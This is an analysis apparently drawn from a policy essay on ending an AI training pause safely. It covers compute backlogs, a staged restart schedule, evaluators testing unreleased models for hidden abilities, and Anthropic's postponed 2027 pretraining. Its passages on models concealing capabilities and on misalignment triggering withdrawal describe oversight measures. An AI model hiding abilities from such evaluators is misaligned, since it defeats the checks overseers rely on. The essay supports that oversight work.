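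Governments are often slow to do what they have promised, even when it is only paperwork. Members of the Paris climate agreement had to submit new national plans by February 2025. By September, only 57 of 194 had done so. Governments would probably take even longer to train inspectors and practise stopping a data centre.

A treaty's collapse usually begins with a change its drafters did not plan for. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that a pact with Moscow prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Stockpiled chips make a late collapse especially dangerous. Forethought calculates that a year-long intelligence explosion could shrink to two weeks if Plan A's deal broke down in 2033, and to about a day if it broke down in 2040.

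### Three times the computing power

Even a planned end to a pause can cause a jump in capabilities. Suppose a company stops training frontier models for a year. Meanwhile, its stock of chips doubles, and smaller experiments make its algorithms 50% more efficient. Its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, triples (2 × 1.5 = 3). A training run that would have taken 90 days before the pause now takes 30.

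The jump would also speed up an intelligence explosion. If ten times the computing power makes an explosion five times as fast, as in Forethought's calculation, doubling the chips would shorten a twelve-month explosion to about seven and a half months, even without better algorithms.

To restart at its old level of effective compute, the company would have to begin with a third of its current chips, which is two thirds of the number it had when the pause began. If a regulator let it use its old number of chips, better algorithms would make its effective compute 50% higher than before the pause.

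The regulator could then raise the limit in steps. But the company's capacity keeps growing, so small steps may never use up the backlog. The table compares two schedules, assuming that capacity continues to triple every year. Amounts are multiples of the effective compute the company had before the pause, and percentages show how much of its current capacity it may use.

| Months after restart | Full capacity | Limit rises 25% every two months | Limit rises 50% every two months |
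|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 (33%) | 1.0 (33%) |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.3 (35%) | 1.5 (42%) |
| 4 | 4.3 | 1.6 (36%) | 2.3 (52%) |
| 6 | 5.2 | 2.0 (38%) | 3.4 (65%) |
| 8 | 6.2 | 2.4 (39%) | 5.1 (81%) |
| 10 | 7.5 | 3.1 (41%) | 7.5 (100%) |

The company would be back to full capacity in ten months with steps of 50%, but it would need more than four and a half years with steps of 25%. If algorithms also went back to tripling in efficiency every year once research resumed, capacity would grow sixfold a year, and returning to full capacity would take nearly two years even with steps of 50%.

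Catching up in ten months avoids a sudden jump, but progress is still much faster than normal. The company's effective compute grows 7.5-fold in that time instead of the usual 2.5-fold. A regulator who wanted the old pace could let the limit at most triple each year. The company would then never be allowed to use the backlog for research, and it would have to use about two thirds of its chips for something else, such as serving customers.

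### Testing each step

A staged restart needs control over both the chips and the ideas that built up during the pause. The extra chips could keep serving customers until some were allowed to be used for research at a new step, with auditors checking the company's accounts. Ideas are harder to hold back. Under Plan A, an international body decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, but Forethought points out that a country that broke the deal could start using the forbidden ones almost at once. In a restart where everyone cooperates, companies could test each new method on small models first and count the measured compute saving towards the limit.

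Evaluators would have to test the company's newest models, including unreleased ones, before the company moved from one step to the next. The AI Futures Project recommends keeping some tests private and briefly training models on AI research tasks to expose hidden abilities. If the models were more capable than expected, the regulator would reduce the computing power available for research.

Two months may be too short for this kind of review, since METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Evaluators already working inside the company could be faster, but if they hadn't finished by then, the limit would have to stay unchanged.

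Someone also has to be able to stop the restart. The AI Futures Project wants each company to name a person who would respond to signs of misalignment and could withdraw a model from internal use. A regulator could add a rule that any increase in the limit lapses unless evaluators confirm it after, say, 60 days. Without that confirmation, the company would have to return to the previous step, even if officials hadn't agreed on an emergency order. It could give up the extra chips and shut down the new model, but its researchers would still know what they had learned from it. This is a reason to keep the steps small, even if the backlog lasts longer.

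### Anthropic's decision in January

Anthropic will face a small version of this problem in January 2027, when it decides whether to begin the pretraining it postponed in November or extend the delay. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the company decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time".

The pause therefore ends when Anthropic judges that it has met both a security standard and an alignment milestone. Amodei's passage does not specify what would count as meeting either one, and the company has not announced a starting date or named the model, as Rojas notes. Anthropic is more likely to resume too soon than too late, because every extra week shortens its lead. If it starts in January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it met the higher standard or accepted a lower one. Extending the pause would be better evidence that the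 standard matters, though the company might have other reasons for a delay.

Others could check the result if Anthropic published its criteria before deciding. For security, it could say whether the model's weights should be safe only from criminals or also from a foreign intelligence service, then ask an outside team to try to steal decoy weights. Alignment is harder to test because the new model does not exist yet, but Anthropic could set targets for its current models and report how many of the flawed reinforcement learning environments it has found and fixed.

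The METR evaluators already inside the company could then report whether it had met each criterion before the training run began. They would also need to see the original schedule and the log of when the run started. Anthropic would have good reason to keep details of its security secret, but the evaluators could still publish a pass or fail for each item and say whether any redactions affected their conclusion. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei wants the law to have evaluators verify that risk controls "operate as described". Anthropic could ask METR to do that in January without waiting for Congress.

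Anthropic could also restart in stages. Its smaller-scale research has continued during the delay, and if its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run that starts six weeks late will get about 13% more out of the same chips. The company could shrink the first run to match and use the full amount of compute only after evaluators had tested the result.
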